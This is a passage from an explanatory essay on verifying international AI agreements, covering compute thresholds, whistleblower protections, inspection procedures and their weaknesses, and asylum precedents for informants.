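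Governments would first have to agree on what counts as a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four set compute thresholds, and of those, two would ban a run the size of Inès's and two would allow it with a license or monitoring.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limit of the four, a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Their draft would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, along with family members at risk. It would also cancel contract terms that forbid reporting and offer asylum and safe travel documents. They note that the agreements behind international nuclear inspections contain no explicit protection for informants, so informants depend on the law of the country they are reporting.

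A credible tip could lead to an inspection within 24 hours of approval. Guards could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but that would not stop an engineer inside from deleting the logs. The approval rule is a bigger weakness, because it requires consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The two countries would also run their own checks. The draft models its inspections on those in the chemical weapons treaty, which gives countries no right to refuse one. However, Scher notes that no country has ever used its right under that treaty to demand an inspection at short notice.

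The draft also lets a researcher's home country oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. If that country is hiding a training run, its official would be present while the researcher decides whether to mention it. The private visits that Baker and colleagues propose would avoid this, but a government with something to hide would have reason to reject them in negotiations.

Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of the draft text because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country. Asylum could draw a similar objection, but it has precedents. In 1992, the United States created up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states, partly for nuclear and chemical weapons experts. Those scientists' old government had collapsed, but an engineer who reports a government still in power would have to get her family out too, and that government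 is unlikely to honor their travel documents.
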